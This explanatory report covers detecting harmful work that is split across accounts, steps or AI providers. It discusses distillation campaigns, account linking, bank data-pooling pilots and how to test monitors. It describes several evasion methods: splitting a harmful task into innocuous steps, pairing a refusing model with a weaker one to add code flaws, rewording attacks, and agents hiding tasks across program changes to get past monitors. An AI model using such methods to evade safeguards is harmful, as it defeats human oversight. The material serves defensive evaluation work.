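Distillation on this scale is splitting by amount. A single request for a careful data analysis looks like ordinary work, and its answer is of little use for training, but millions of such answers make a valuable training set.

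Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports over 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to AI models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used to copy Claude with requests from unrelated customers.

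In September, Anthropic reported a larger campaign, which it attributes to Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, and the total from May to July was over 151 million. In June, the company had told US senators about far fewer exchanges by Alibaba, nearly 29 million through 25,000 accounts since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The two counts cover different periods. Anthropic may also have linked more traffic to Alibaba after June, since such counts include only the traffic that has been linked.

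Dividing the September figures by accounts and days shows how differently these operations would look to a check on each account.

| Operation, according to Anthropic | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 13 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | 280 |
| Alibaba, peak day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 860 |

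A limit of 500 exchanges a day would have stopped the average Alibaba account at the peak, but not the average account in the other three operations. Many honest developers make more than six requests in an hour. At a limit of 100 a day, 3 million exchanges would take 30,000 accounts, not far beyond the size of the proxy network Anthropic described in February.

These accusations come from a company that competes with the accused and supports US restrictions on chip exports to China. Its reports give conclusions about who controlled the accounts, but not the records an outsider would need to check those conclusions. The US government has since made similar accusations in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), which names six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

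OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* also describes attempts since July 2026 to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence.

Chen and Zhang (2026) report Tian Feng's response in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Tian, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese AI. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment.

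### Signs that accounts belong together

Fraudulent accounts often share features that separate customers' accounts would not. Anthropic says that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had coordinated timing and identical traffic patterns. It also compared network addresses and looked for prompts with the same structure. One prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst is not suspicious by itself, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same skill, suggest a single operator.

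Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types and accessed Claude in different ways. Anthropic says it identified the company from details attached to the requests, which matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of MiniMax's traffic matched the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

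Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

Shared infrastructure can identify the reseller instead of the user. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so treating each pool of accounts as one user would have combined three companies. A single account can also have many users. In another case, one account served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller, one of whom used Claude to draft a grant application for poxvirus research. The account's history mixed that customer's work with everyone else's, much as some bank reports combine hundreds of unrelated parties.

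Linking accounts can't catch a developer that gets a model's outputs without using any accounts of its own. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, which had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations with Claude. The people who wrote the prompts may have been honest customers with ordinary needs. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this trade in conversations as harder to stop than direct copying.

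### When a link is wrong

A very accurate test can still produce many false links, because it compares pairs of accounts. One million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. If the test wrongly links one unrelated pair in a billion, it creates about 500 false links. At an error rate of one in a million, it creates about 500,000, so each account is wrongly linked to one other on average.

False links also form chains. If a company links account A to B and B to C, all three share one budget and one history. If false links are random and average more than one per account, these chains join a large share of all customers into a single group.

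Requiring several signs at once reduces these errors less than one might expect, because the signs often share an innocent cause. Thirty students doing the same assignment may use one campus network, work at the same hours and paste in the same prompt. Employees of one firm may also share a payment card. These people are the most likely to suffer from a false link. One student's heavy use could use up the budget for all thirty, and one student's suspicious prompts could count against the rest.

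Even a correct link can harm an innocent customer, because proxy services often use access keys stolen from legitimate companies. The key is part of the campaign, but its owner is a victim, so cancelling the key makes more sense than banning the owner.

The response should therefore depend on the strength of the link. A weak link might justify asking for more information, but a ban should require much stronger evidence. Anthropic does roughly this. It bans accounts when it is confident that they belong to a campaign, and it can ask users to verify their identity when it has only signs of abuse. An honest customer can then usually keep their account after a few minutes of verification, although someone without suitable documents could still lose access.

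Linking steps is much easier when only a company's own staff use its agents. Employees already sign in under their own names, so the company can attach each employee's identity to every agent and session they start.

### Pooling records between banks

Money launderers recruit many people to deposit cash in small amounts at different banks, a practice called smurfing. The same-day aggregation rule can't combine these deposits because it covers only each bank's own records. Two projects of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, tested how much combining information would help.

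The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) used artificial data, because real payment records are confidential and nobody knows which of them involve undetected crime. The researchers simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses across 29 financial institutions in six countries. They then added money-laundering schemes, such as depositing cash in amounts below the reporting limit and then moving it through several accounts.

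The researchers ran the detectors on three sets of payment records: each institution's own, those combined within each country, and those combined across all six countries. In some tests, they also encrypted account identifiers and added random noise to the transaction data.

| Records available to the detector | Method | Launderers found |
|---|---|---|
| One institution's | Fixed rules | Up to 25% |
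| One institution's | Machine learning | More than twice as many |
| One country's, with privacy protection | Machine learning | About 60% |
| All six countries', with privacy protection | Machine learning | About 75% |
| All six countries', without privacy protection | Machine learning | About 80% |

Better models produced much of the project's headline gain, from 25% to 75%, before anyone shared records, and pooling records produced the rest. Combining the protected records of all six countries also cut false alarms by about 80% compared with fixed rules at separate institutions.

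The researchers also had institutions train a model together without sharing any transactions. Each institution found more launderers among its own customers but often missed connections to launderers at other institutions. False alarms fell by only 40%. AI companies would face the same limit if they shared a trained detector but no account information. Each company could check its own traffic better but still couldn't link it to steps taken at other companies.

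The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*, run with the Bank of England, gives a better estimate of what pooling adds, because it gave banks a strong model from the start. Its artificial data covered 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, 308 million transactions over a year and 2,000 laundering schemes. The payment system's operator had records from all the banks, but they showed only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. The operator calculated a risk score for each account, which the banks' own models could use.

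| Laundering patterns | Bank alone | Payment system alone | Bank using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The figures are the share of illicit accounts found when each detector flags the riskiest 1% of accounts. The scores helped banks find 12% more illicit accounts overall, a rise of five percentage points, and about a quarter more when the pattern was new. Detection improved most for complex schemes that used many accounts at several banks, and less for schemes that used few accounts or moved money partly outside the payment system.

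Hertha also shows that wider searches wrongly flag many honest customers. Among the 500 accounts that the payment system rated riskiest, only 5% were innocent. To find 51% of the illicit accounts, the system had to flag so many accounts that 73% of those flagged were innocent.

Both projects had advantages that real institutions lack. The simulated launderers followed patterns the designers chose, and Aurora's records had no missing fields. The detectors also learned from correctly labelled examples. In Hertha, detectors with labelled examples found 39% of illicit accounts, while those without found only 6%. Institutions would therefore need to tell each other which suspicions they later confirmed.

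### Work spread over several AI companies

A user can also divide a task between models from different companies. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this with models that are now old. The method gave the difficult but harmless part of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful part to a weaker model that was less likely to refuse.

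Jones and colleagues tested whether models could be used to write working programs with a deliberate security flaw, using 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each. Claude 3 Opus never produced a flawed program when asked, and the open model Llama 2 70B succeeded in only 2% of cases. When Claude wrote a secure program and Llama then added the flaw, the success rate was 43%. When Llama did both steps, it was only 3%, so the gain came from combining the models.

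The benefit was smaller when the weaker model could already do more on its own. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude's help. GPT-4 judged all the results, so the exact rates are less certain than if security experts had checked them.

Anthropic could not have detected this from its own records, however long it kept them, because Claude received only an ordinary programming request. The weaker model can run on the user's own computer, and then no company has a record of the harmful part.

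OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company increasingly found attackers who appeared to be using several AI models. In 2026, Anthropic described a network of deceptive dating apps in which Claude wrote messages for invented people, one outside model suggested replies to paid workers, and another made profile pictures. Over two weeks, the network used more than 4,700 invented people to talk to at least 25,000 users. Each conversation with Claude looked like ordinary role-play because it showed neither the payments nor the deception.

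### What AI companies share

AI companies already exchange some information about misuse. Anthropic passed its findings about the dating apps to the other companies whose models the operators had used. It also says it shares technical indicators of copying campaigns with AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These indicators are details that help others recognise the same operators. In some of the February cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own systems, which helped Anthropic decide who was responsible.

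This sharing follows an investigation, so it works best when one company has already found something suspicious. It would not have helped in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, since nobody has a reason to investigate a request for a secure program. To catch such cases, someone would have to compare records from different companies that look innocent on their own.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to go further and compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which are services that give customers access to many companies' models. Aggregators resemble the payment system in Hertha in that requests to several companies pass through them. But the agencies say these services automatically obscure information about their users, and users don't have to go through one.

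Sharing also increases the harm from a false link. If one company bans a customer by mistake, the customer can go to another, unless that company has received the same warning. BIS Innovation Hub reports that banks sometimes drop customers simply to reduce their exposure to financial crime. An AI company that receives a warning about a customer might do the same. Hertha's design reduces this risk, because a bank treats the shared score as one piece of evidence and makes its own decision. A shared warning between AI companies should also have an expiry date, and the company that issued it should have to correct it if it proves wrong.

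### The privacy objection

A company has to know more about all its users to recognise one of them across accounts. People ask AI systems about illnesses, debts and legal problems, and many have good reasons to keep separate accounts for work and private life. A record that joined these accounts, perhaps across several companies, would cover people who had nearly all done nothing wrong, and it would be valuable to thieves and governments.

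The investigations into copying provide a real example of this concern. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Its report describes what some of those customers were working on, including an engineer's internal system for a state-owned company. The customers had not chosen to use Claude and probably did not know that Anthropic could read their requests.

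One reply is to ask for proof of identity only where the possible harm is serious, so most people could continue to use ordinary features under any name. Anthropic argues that companies should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users, because the same question can come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons developer. This approach doesn't suit copying campaigns, because their requests are ordinary and there is no obviously risky feature to put behind an identity check. Determined users can also borrow or buy identities.

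Another approach is to look for patterns in groups of conversations before looking at individuals. Anthropic's Clio system, introduced in 2024, does this. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, describes each group and hides groups with too few people. An analyst can learn what many users are doing without reading their conversations.

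In September 2024, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules. But to remove the network, Anthropic had to identify its accounts, so grouped analysis mainly protects the privacy of people whose groups raise no concern. It is also less suited to catching tasks split by function, because the pieces may fall into different groups. Someone with only a few accounts may be in a group too small for Clio to show.

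Hertha also supports sharing less about each step. The payment system found 39% of illicit accounts using a few facts about each payment, while banks found 44% using far more information about their customers. AI companies could likewise compare coded versions of payment details instead of names and conversations. However, the BIS Innovation Hub warns that encrypted identifiers are not anonymous, since anyone with the key can trace them back to a person. Its attempt to encrypt all of Aurora's transaction data also failed because the encrypted data became too large to process.

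Finally, if a company keeps records for only a limited time, a patient user could wait until it has deleted those of the earlier steps. Some business customers have agreements under which an AI service keeps none of their content. Anthropic says that one platform for life-science researchers used such a service to hide its requests. Anthropic banned the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days, and the platform's users continued to reach Claude through partners that kept no content.

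A company can often delete a conversation and keep only the facts it needs to enforce a rule. For the rule about the employee and salary lists, it needs one entry per person for each list. It could delete the messages after 30 days and keep the entries for as long as the lists remain sensitive. If it uses a monitor that reads whole conversations, it has to keep the messages.

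## How to test whether a check catches splitting

A company can have budgets, monitors and linked accounts and still not know whether they would stop a split attack. Most tests of monitors give one verdict on each finished trajectory, so they don't show whether the alarm came in time to stop the attack. Many also use attacks that a check on single steps would have caught, so a good result on them is no evidence that the monitor can catch splitting.

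### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues at the University of Oxford designed their benchmark of about 6,200 synthetic trajectories to measure when a monitor raises its first alarm.

| Type of trajectory | Number | Counted as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Split tasks and their harmless counterparts | 1,165 | 582 |
| Split tasks with harmless requests mixed in | 582 | 582 |
| Split tasks that the agent refuses partway through | 1,644 | 0 |
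| Prompt injections that the agent obeys or ignores | 2,828 | 1,881 |

The split tasks came from an earlier dataset, where each harmful goal is split into three to thirteen requests, typically seven. That dataset had only the user's messages, so an open model, Gemma 4, wrote the rest. The researchers estimate that generating everything took 8 to 11 hours on one high-end graphics processor, so a company could afford to build a similar set around its own tools.

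In the mixed version, each gap between two harmful requests has a 50% chance of containing a harmless request. The refusal examples copy 548 harmful trajectories up to a chosen point, where the agent declines to continue. Each trajectory has three such versions, with the refusal at the first harmful action, at the final goal or somewhere between.

### The harm window

Three points in a harmful trajectory define the harm window. E is where the agent first commits to an action that is harmful in itself, O is where it first commits to the overall goal, and X is the tool call that carries out that goal. The window runs from E to X, and a monitor's detection counts only if its first alarm falls within that window.

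In the task that begins with a phishing email, the agent drafts the email at message 14. Nobody has received it yet, so the window opens only at message 25, when the agent says it will send the email to a company's staff. The agent then collects passwords and logs in as an employee. At message 67 it says it will email the company's financial data to the attacker, and the window closes at message 68, when it does so. This window is 44 messages long, compared with a median of 10 for split tasks.

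The measure scores an alarm at message 67 the same as one at message 25, even though the agent stole the passwords in between. A company that wants to protect the passwords would want a narrower window.

The start of the window also depends on judgement. Claude Opus 5 chose it for every split task, and a GPT model that labelled 40 of the same trajectories picked the same message in 27. In 105 of the 1,164 harmful split trajectories, Claude found no action that was harmful in itself. Pramod and colleagues left these trajectories out when they calculated recall and timing.

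### Why most alarms came early

The table gives the results on split tasks, including the mixed ones, when Gemma 4 was also the monitor. Recall and timing are the best each design achieved at a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Intent, from the full history | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
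| Agent's latest action, from the full history | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations picked out of the history | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest recall had the worst timing. Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early, and late alarms occurred in at most 3% of harmful trajectories for any of these designs.

An alarm raised after data has left the company is too late to prevent the leak. An early alarm stops the agent before it does harm, but the reviewer who opens the case finds only a web search or an unsent draft, and may well clear it and let the agent continue. If the system blocks automatically, early alarms also interrupt honest users, who search the web and write drafts too.

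Some of the early alarms were better than their score. The full-history monitor that judged intent often flagged the user's request one message before the agent acted on it, which is an ideal time to intervene. When the researchers counted only alarms on the agent's own messages, this monitor's share inside the window rose from 17% to 41%. They also read 21 early alarms from three designs and found that 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, two were on already harmful steps that the label had missed, and one had no good reason.

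Mixing in harmless requests lowered recall by only one to five percentage points, but about 70% of the requests in a typical mixed task still belonged to the attack. Brown and colleagues found a much larger effect when harmless prompts made up most of the traffic.

Refusals caused more trouble for the monitors. When the agent refused at the first harmful point, the monitor that read the full history for intent still flagged 95% of the trajectories. It gave the refusals an average suspicion score of 9.3 out of 10, apparently because declining to help with fraud confirms that someone wanted it. The monitor that judged the agent's actions almost never flagged the refusal, but it had already flagged 47% of these trajectories during the preparation. A test set without refusals would have hidden both problems.

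### Counting the steps between harm and alarm

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a check raises an alarm soon after a coding agent first breaks the rules. Its benchmark has 9,429 agent trajectories, based on 127 patterns of real incidents, and each harmful trajectory has a label marking the step where the agent first breaks the rules. The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful trajectories in which the alarm comes at that step or within the next three.

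Four detectors were tested on 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs of the same tasks. The last column is the early intervention rate multiplied by recall.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Early intervention rate | Caught in time, of all harmful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 23% | 20% |
| 23 types of rule | 24% | 25% | 8% | 2% |
| Text patterns, with a language model for unclear steps | 76% | 44% | 40% | 30% |
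| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95% | 6% | 89% | 85% |

The text patterns flagged 86% of the harmful runs, but on average they fired five steps before anything went wrong. An alarm at a random step would have had an early intervention rate of 24%, about the same as the patterns' rate. The patterns matched ordinary code, so most of their apparent catches were false alarms that happened to occur in harmful runs.

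The last column is fairer for comparing detectors. The early intervention rate excludes missed attacks, so a detector that caught only one attack in a hundred, but caught it promptly, would score 100%. The Oxford measure instead divides by all harmful trajectories with a labelled window, including those the monitor missed.

The two measures also give different results for slow attacks. An alarm halfway through the phishing task falls inside the harm window, but Felicia and colleagues would count it as too late, because their limit reflects how quickly a person or an automatic switch can stop an agent. Their shorter limit suits a single destructive command. Each harmful run in their benchmark departs from its task at one particular step, so the 89% doesn't measure how well a language model would time its alarms on a split task.

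Neither measure works when the agent copies the customer table, because none of the 250 calls is the first harmful one. The harm grows with every record, so testers should count how many records the agent copied before the alarm.

### Ten attacks in a million sessions

A false-positive rate of 10% is far too high for most real traffic. Let π be the share of sessions that are attacks, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

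π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·f)

Suppose a company's agents run a million sessions, ten of which are attacks. A monitor with 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate would catch nine or ten of the attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. At five minutes each, checking the false alarms would take more than 8,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for over four people.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Share of alarms that are real |
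|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 10,500 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 or 10 | About half |

The table is generous because it holds recall at 95%. In practice, a stricter threshold also misses more attacks.

A benchmark can hide a detector's false alarm problem if attacks make up a much larger share of its runs than they do in real use. Felicia and colleagues calculated that 60% of their language model's alarms would be real if 8.1% of runs were harmful, as in their larger test set. If only ten in a million sessions were attacks, about one in 5,900 of the same detector's alarms would be real.

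Some monitors can't reach a low false-positive rate at any threshold. Pramod and colleagues tested their three main monitor designs on both split tasks and prompt injection, with a false-positive limit of 2%. In five of the six combinations, no threshold met the limit. The monitors gave the highest possible score to too many harmless trajectories, so any threshold that flagged an attack also flagged those trajectories.

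A second check can reduce the load on reviewers. If a slower monitor reads the 100,000 flagged sessions and wrongly confirms 1% of them, people have only 1,000 false alarms to review. But the company has to measure that 1% on harmless sessions the first monitor flagged. These look more like attacks than ordinary traffic does, so the second monitor will probably make more mistakes on them.

### How many harmless cases a test needs

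Suppose a company wants to show that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. It runs the check on n harmless cases and gets no alarms. If the true rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5% when p is 0.1%:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

The company therefore needs about 3,000 harmless cases with no alarms. In general, seeing no alarms in n cases supports a rate below roughly 3/n. If one alarm occurs, the company needs about 4,750 cases to support the same claim.

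Few published tests are this large. The Oxford benchmark has 583 harmless counterparts to its split tasks, so even if a monitor flagged none of them, the result would show only that its false-alarm rate is below about 0.5%. To show a rate of 0.001%, at which half the alarms in the earlier table are real, a company would need 300,000 harmless cases, which it can realistically get only from its own recorded traffic. A few of those sessions may be undetected attacks, so someone should read each session the check flags before counting it as a false alarm.

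The same arithmetic limits claims about recall. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, tested a safeguard against attacks in which several agents each contribute a harmless-looking piece of a harmful program. None of 50 attacks succeeded against any of the four models they tried. They note that a result of 0 out of 50 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 7.1%. (The 3/n approximation gives 6%, because their method is slightly more cautious.)

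These calculations assume that the cases are independent. If 3,000 sessions come from 30 employees who each do the same job every day, the company has tested its check on about 30 kinds of work. The company should sample from as many users, tasks and weeks as it can.

### Defining the harm and checking the pieces

A test of the customer table should begin by stating the forbidden result precisely. If the company can tolerate losing 5,000 records, the forbidden result is that one principal obtains more than 5,000 different records, through any number of calls, sessions or accounts. A program can check for this in the database's log because the testers know which accounts they control.

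Testers should label a session malicious only if the attack took effect. King and colleagues required their records to confirm the effect. When they also counted sessions in which the attack did not take effect, including those where the agent loaded the malicious material but never used it, AUC fell by 0.08 to 0.18. A detector that looks for effects should not flag those sessions, so counting them as attacks would understate its accuracy.

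The testers then run each step of the attack through the per-step check without showing it the earlier steps. Kothamasu and colleagues did this for DecompBench, where guard models judged about 97% of the subtasks harmless. Without this test, a company can think it has caught splitting when the per-step check would have caught the attack anyway. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences. The system caught all 180 attacks that its developers had spread over several requests. The developers warn that such a result is evidence of a defence against splitting only if each item in the attack passes the check on its own.

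Hu and Wang report that one trained detector, which judged single steps, reached an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84 on attacks that had only been divided, because the pieces still contained suspicious traces. Its AUC fell to about 0.50 when the pieces looked like ordinary tool results.

They also prove a limit on what any check on one step can do. Let ε be the total variation distance between harmless steps and attack steps. To find it, compare how often the two kinds of step fall into each possible set of observations, and take the largest difference. Then

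recall − false-positive rate ≤ ε

If this distance is 2%, a check that flags 1% of ordinary steps can flag at most 3% of the attack's steps, however good its model is. So if the existing per-step check flags the attack steps much more often than ordinary ones, the attack set is not yet a good test of splitting. Testers should also report the per-step check's results beside those of the new check, so that readers can see what difference remembering earlier steps made.

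### Harmless twins

Each attack should be paired with a harmless trajectory that resembles it in everything except the forbidden result. For the customer table, one such trajectory could be an agent reading 1,500 records to find every late delivery. Another could be an agent reading the same 500 customers' records each morning for a month, which adds up to thousands of reads but only 500 different records.

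A useless detector can get an excellent score if the attacks in a test are poorly matched to the harmless runs. Hu and Wang trained a classifier on only the length of each run in R-Judge, a public collection of recorded agent runs, and it reached an AUC of 0.94. When they gave it attacks of the same length as the harmless runs, it did no better than guessing.

The harmless cases must also include some that resemble attacks. Hu and Wang tested another monitor that looked for signs of program code in the agents' combined output, and it reached an average AUC of 0.87. When the harmless runs contained realistic code too, the AUC fell to 0.09. This means the monitor ranked a harmless run as more suspicious than an attack about nine times out of ten, so it would have been unusable in a company whose agents write software.

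Failed attacks are no substitute for ordinary work when measuring a check's false positives. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) is about a detector for planted instructions in an agent's stored notes. Its developers first measured false positives on sessions where a defence had stopped the attack. They then tested the detector on ordinary sessions, in which an agent looked up a deadline or meeting time and emailed the team. The false-positive rate was as high as 57.6%, because the detector flagged any agent that recalled something from memory before sending a message.

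King and colleagues took more care with their harmless sessions, which had to start programs, search files and, where the task required it, contact outside servers. On the measurements that best identified attacks, the typical harmless session matched the typical malicious one, so a detector could not succeed just by flagging busy agents.

### Varying the attack

A check may catch one version of an attack and miss another that does the same damage. Testers should vary the size of the steps, the time between them, the share of harmless work around them and the number of accounts. It helps to change one of these at a time, then combine the changes that make the check miss the most attacks.

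The next table shows how many records someone could copy from the customer table before the first alarm, with each of two checks working alone. One check limits each account to 2,000 records in any 24 hours. The other limits each account to 10,000 different records over its lifetime.

| Version of the attack | Daily limit | Lifetime limit |
|---|---|---|
| One account, 200 records per call, one call a minute | 2,000 | 10,000 |
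| The same, but 20 records per call | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 records per call, with nine harmless emails between calls | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| One account, 1,500 records a day | 50,000, no alarm | 10,000 |
| 25 accounts, 2,000 records each | 50,000, no alarm | 50,000, no alarm |

The daily limit raises an alarm in three of the five versions, each time before the company has lost 5,000 records, the most it can tolerate losing. The lifetime limit has higher recall, with alarms in four versions, but all four come after that point. The company could lower the lifetime limit to 5,000, but a support agent that serves 40 new customers a day would then reach it after 125 working days. Only linking the 25 accounts helps against the version that spreads the requests across them.

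Harmless emails don't change the results here because both checks count only records. They could greatly affect a monitor that reads only the last 20 steps, so the testers should repeat every test in the table for each check.

A trained detector can also look better than it is when the test attacks are of the same type as those in its training. King and colleagues sorted their attacks into seven families and, in one set of tests, kept a whole family out of training. A company that trains its monitor on examples of customer records being copied could likewise test it on another harm that builds up in small steps, such as many small refunds to one bank account.

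### Setting the threshold in advance

Testers should choose the alarm threshold on one set of harmless cases and measure the results on another. If they choose it after seeing the test results, they tend to pick a value that suits those cases.

The harm-window figures in the Oxford results have this weakness because Pramod and colleagues picked the best threshold for each figure from the test data. When they instead fixed the thresholds beforehand on 58 separate harmless trajectories, recall hardly changed, but the share of first alarms inside the harm window fell from 50% to 38% for the best design. It fell from 43% to 21% for the monitor that judged actions from the full history, and from 17% to 4% for the one that judged intent. The monitor that read only the current message stayed at 33%, which moved it ahead of both full-history monitors.

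Fifty-eight cases are too few to set a threshold reliably. The researchers aimed for a false-positive rate of 10%, but the monitor that judged actions had a rate of 13%. When they ran the quotation design with a different model, Qwen3.6, the threshold was much too strict, giving a false-positive rate of 1.3% and recall of 54%. The best threshold would have given 86% recall.

Testers should make sure the monitor is working before they trust these numbers. With the wrong setting, Qwen3.6 used its whole output allowance on reasoning and stopped before it gave a score. The software recorded the lowest score each time, and the AUC was 0.50 instead of 0.97. Pramod and colleagues noticed that the number of different scores had dropped from 303 to 10. Anyone can check for this sign without knowing which trajectories are harmful.

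For each version of the attack, the final report should give recall, the delay before the alarm and the harm done during that delay. It should also give the false-positive rate and the number of harmless cases used to measure it. Delay should be reported in both steps and hours, because sequential tests such as CUSUM measure it in steps and a reviewer also needs to know how long those steps take. If the check only alerts a person, the harm should include whatever the agent does before that person responds.

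### Opponents who adapt

A fixed test set measures the average chance of catching the attacks in it, but a real opponent can keep trying until one works. If a check always catches 19 of 20 versions of an attack and never catches the twentieth, its recall on a test set of all 20 is 95%, but it will miss every attempt by an opponent who has found the twentieth version and keeps using it.

Even a check with no such gap gets weaker if the opponent can retry. If each attempt independently has a 95% chance of being caught, and the only penalty is a closed account, an opponent who makes 14 attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

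Pramod and colleagues tried to measure this on recorded trajectories. They had a language model reword attacks that a monitor had caught, without changing the harmful actions. At most 5 of 40 reworded attacks got past the monitor. This result may understate the risk from a live attacker, which can also choose different actions.

They contrast their result with two tests in which the agent was the adversary and chose its own actions. In SLEIGHT-Bench, a set of 40 attacks built to evade monitors, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% missed 20 of the attacks in all ten trials. In the other test, agents spread a hidden task over several changes to a program, and at least 65% of the attacks escaped detection. A user who splits a task has less control over the agent's actions than these adversaries had, so the success rate for such users probably lies between the two results.

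After running its fixed tests, a company should therefore have skilled testers try to cause the forbidden result in a copy of the system. The testers should see only what a real user would see, such as whether a request went through, and be able to change their approach after each attempt. The company should report the most damaging version of the result they found, how long it took them to find it and how many accounts they used. It can then add their successful attacks to the fixed tests to check whether a change to the agent, its tools or the monitor has brought back an old weakness.
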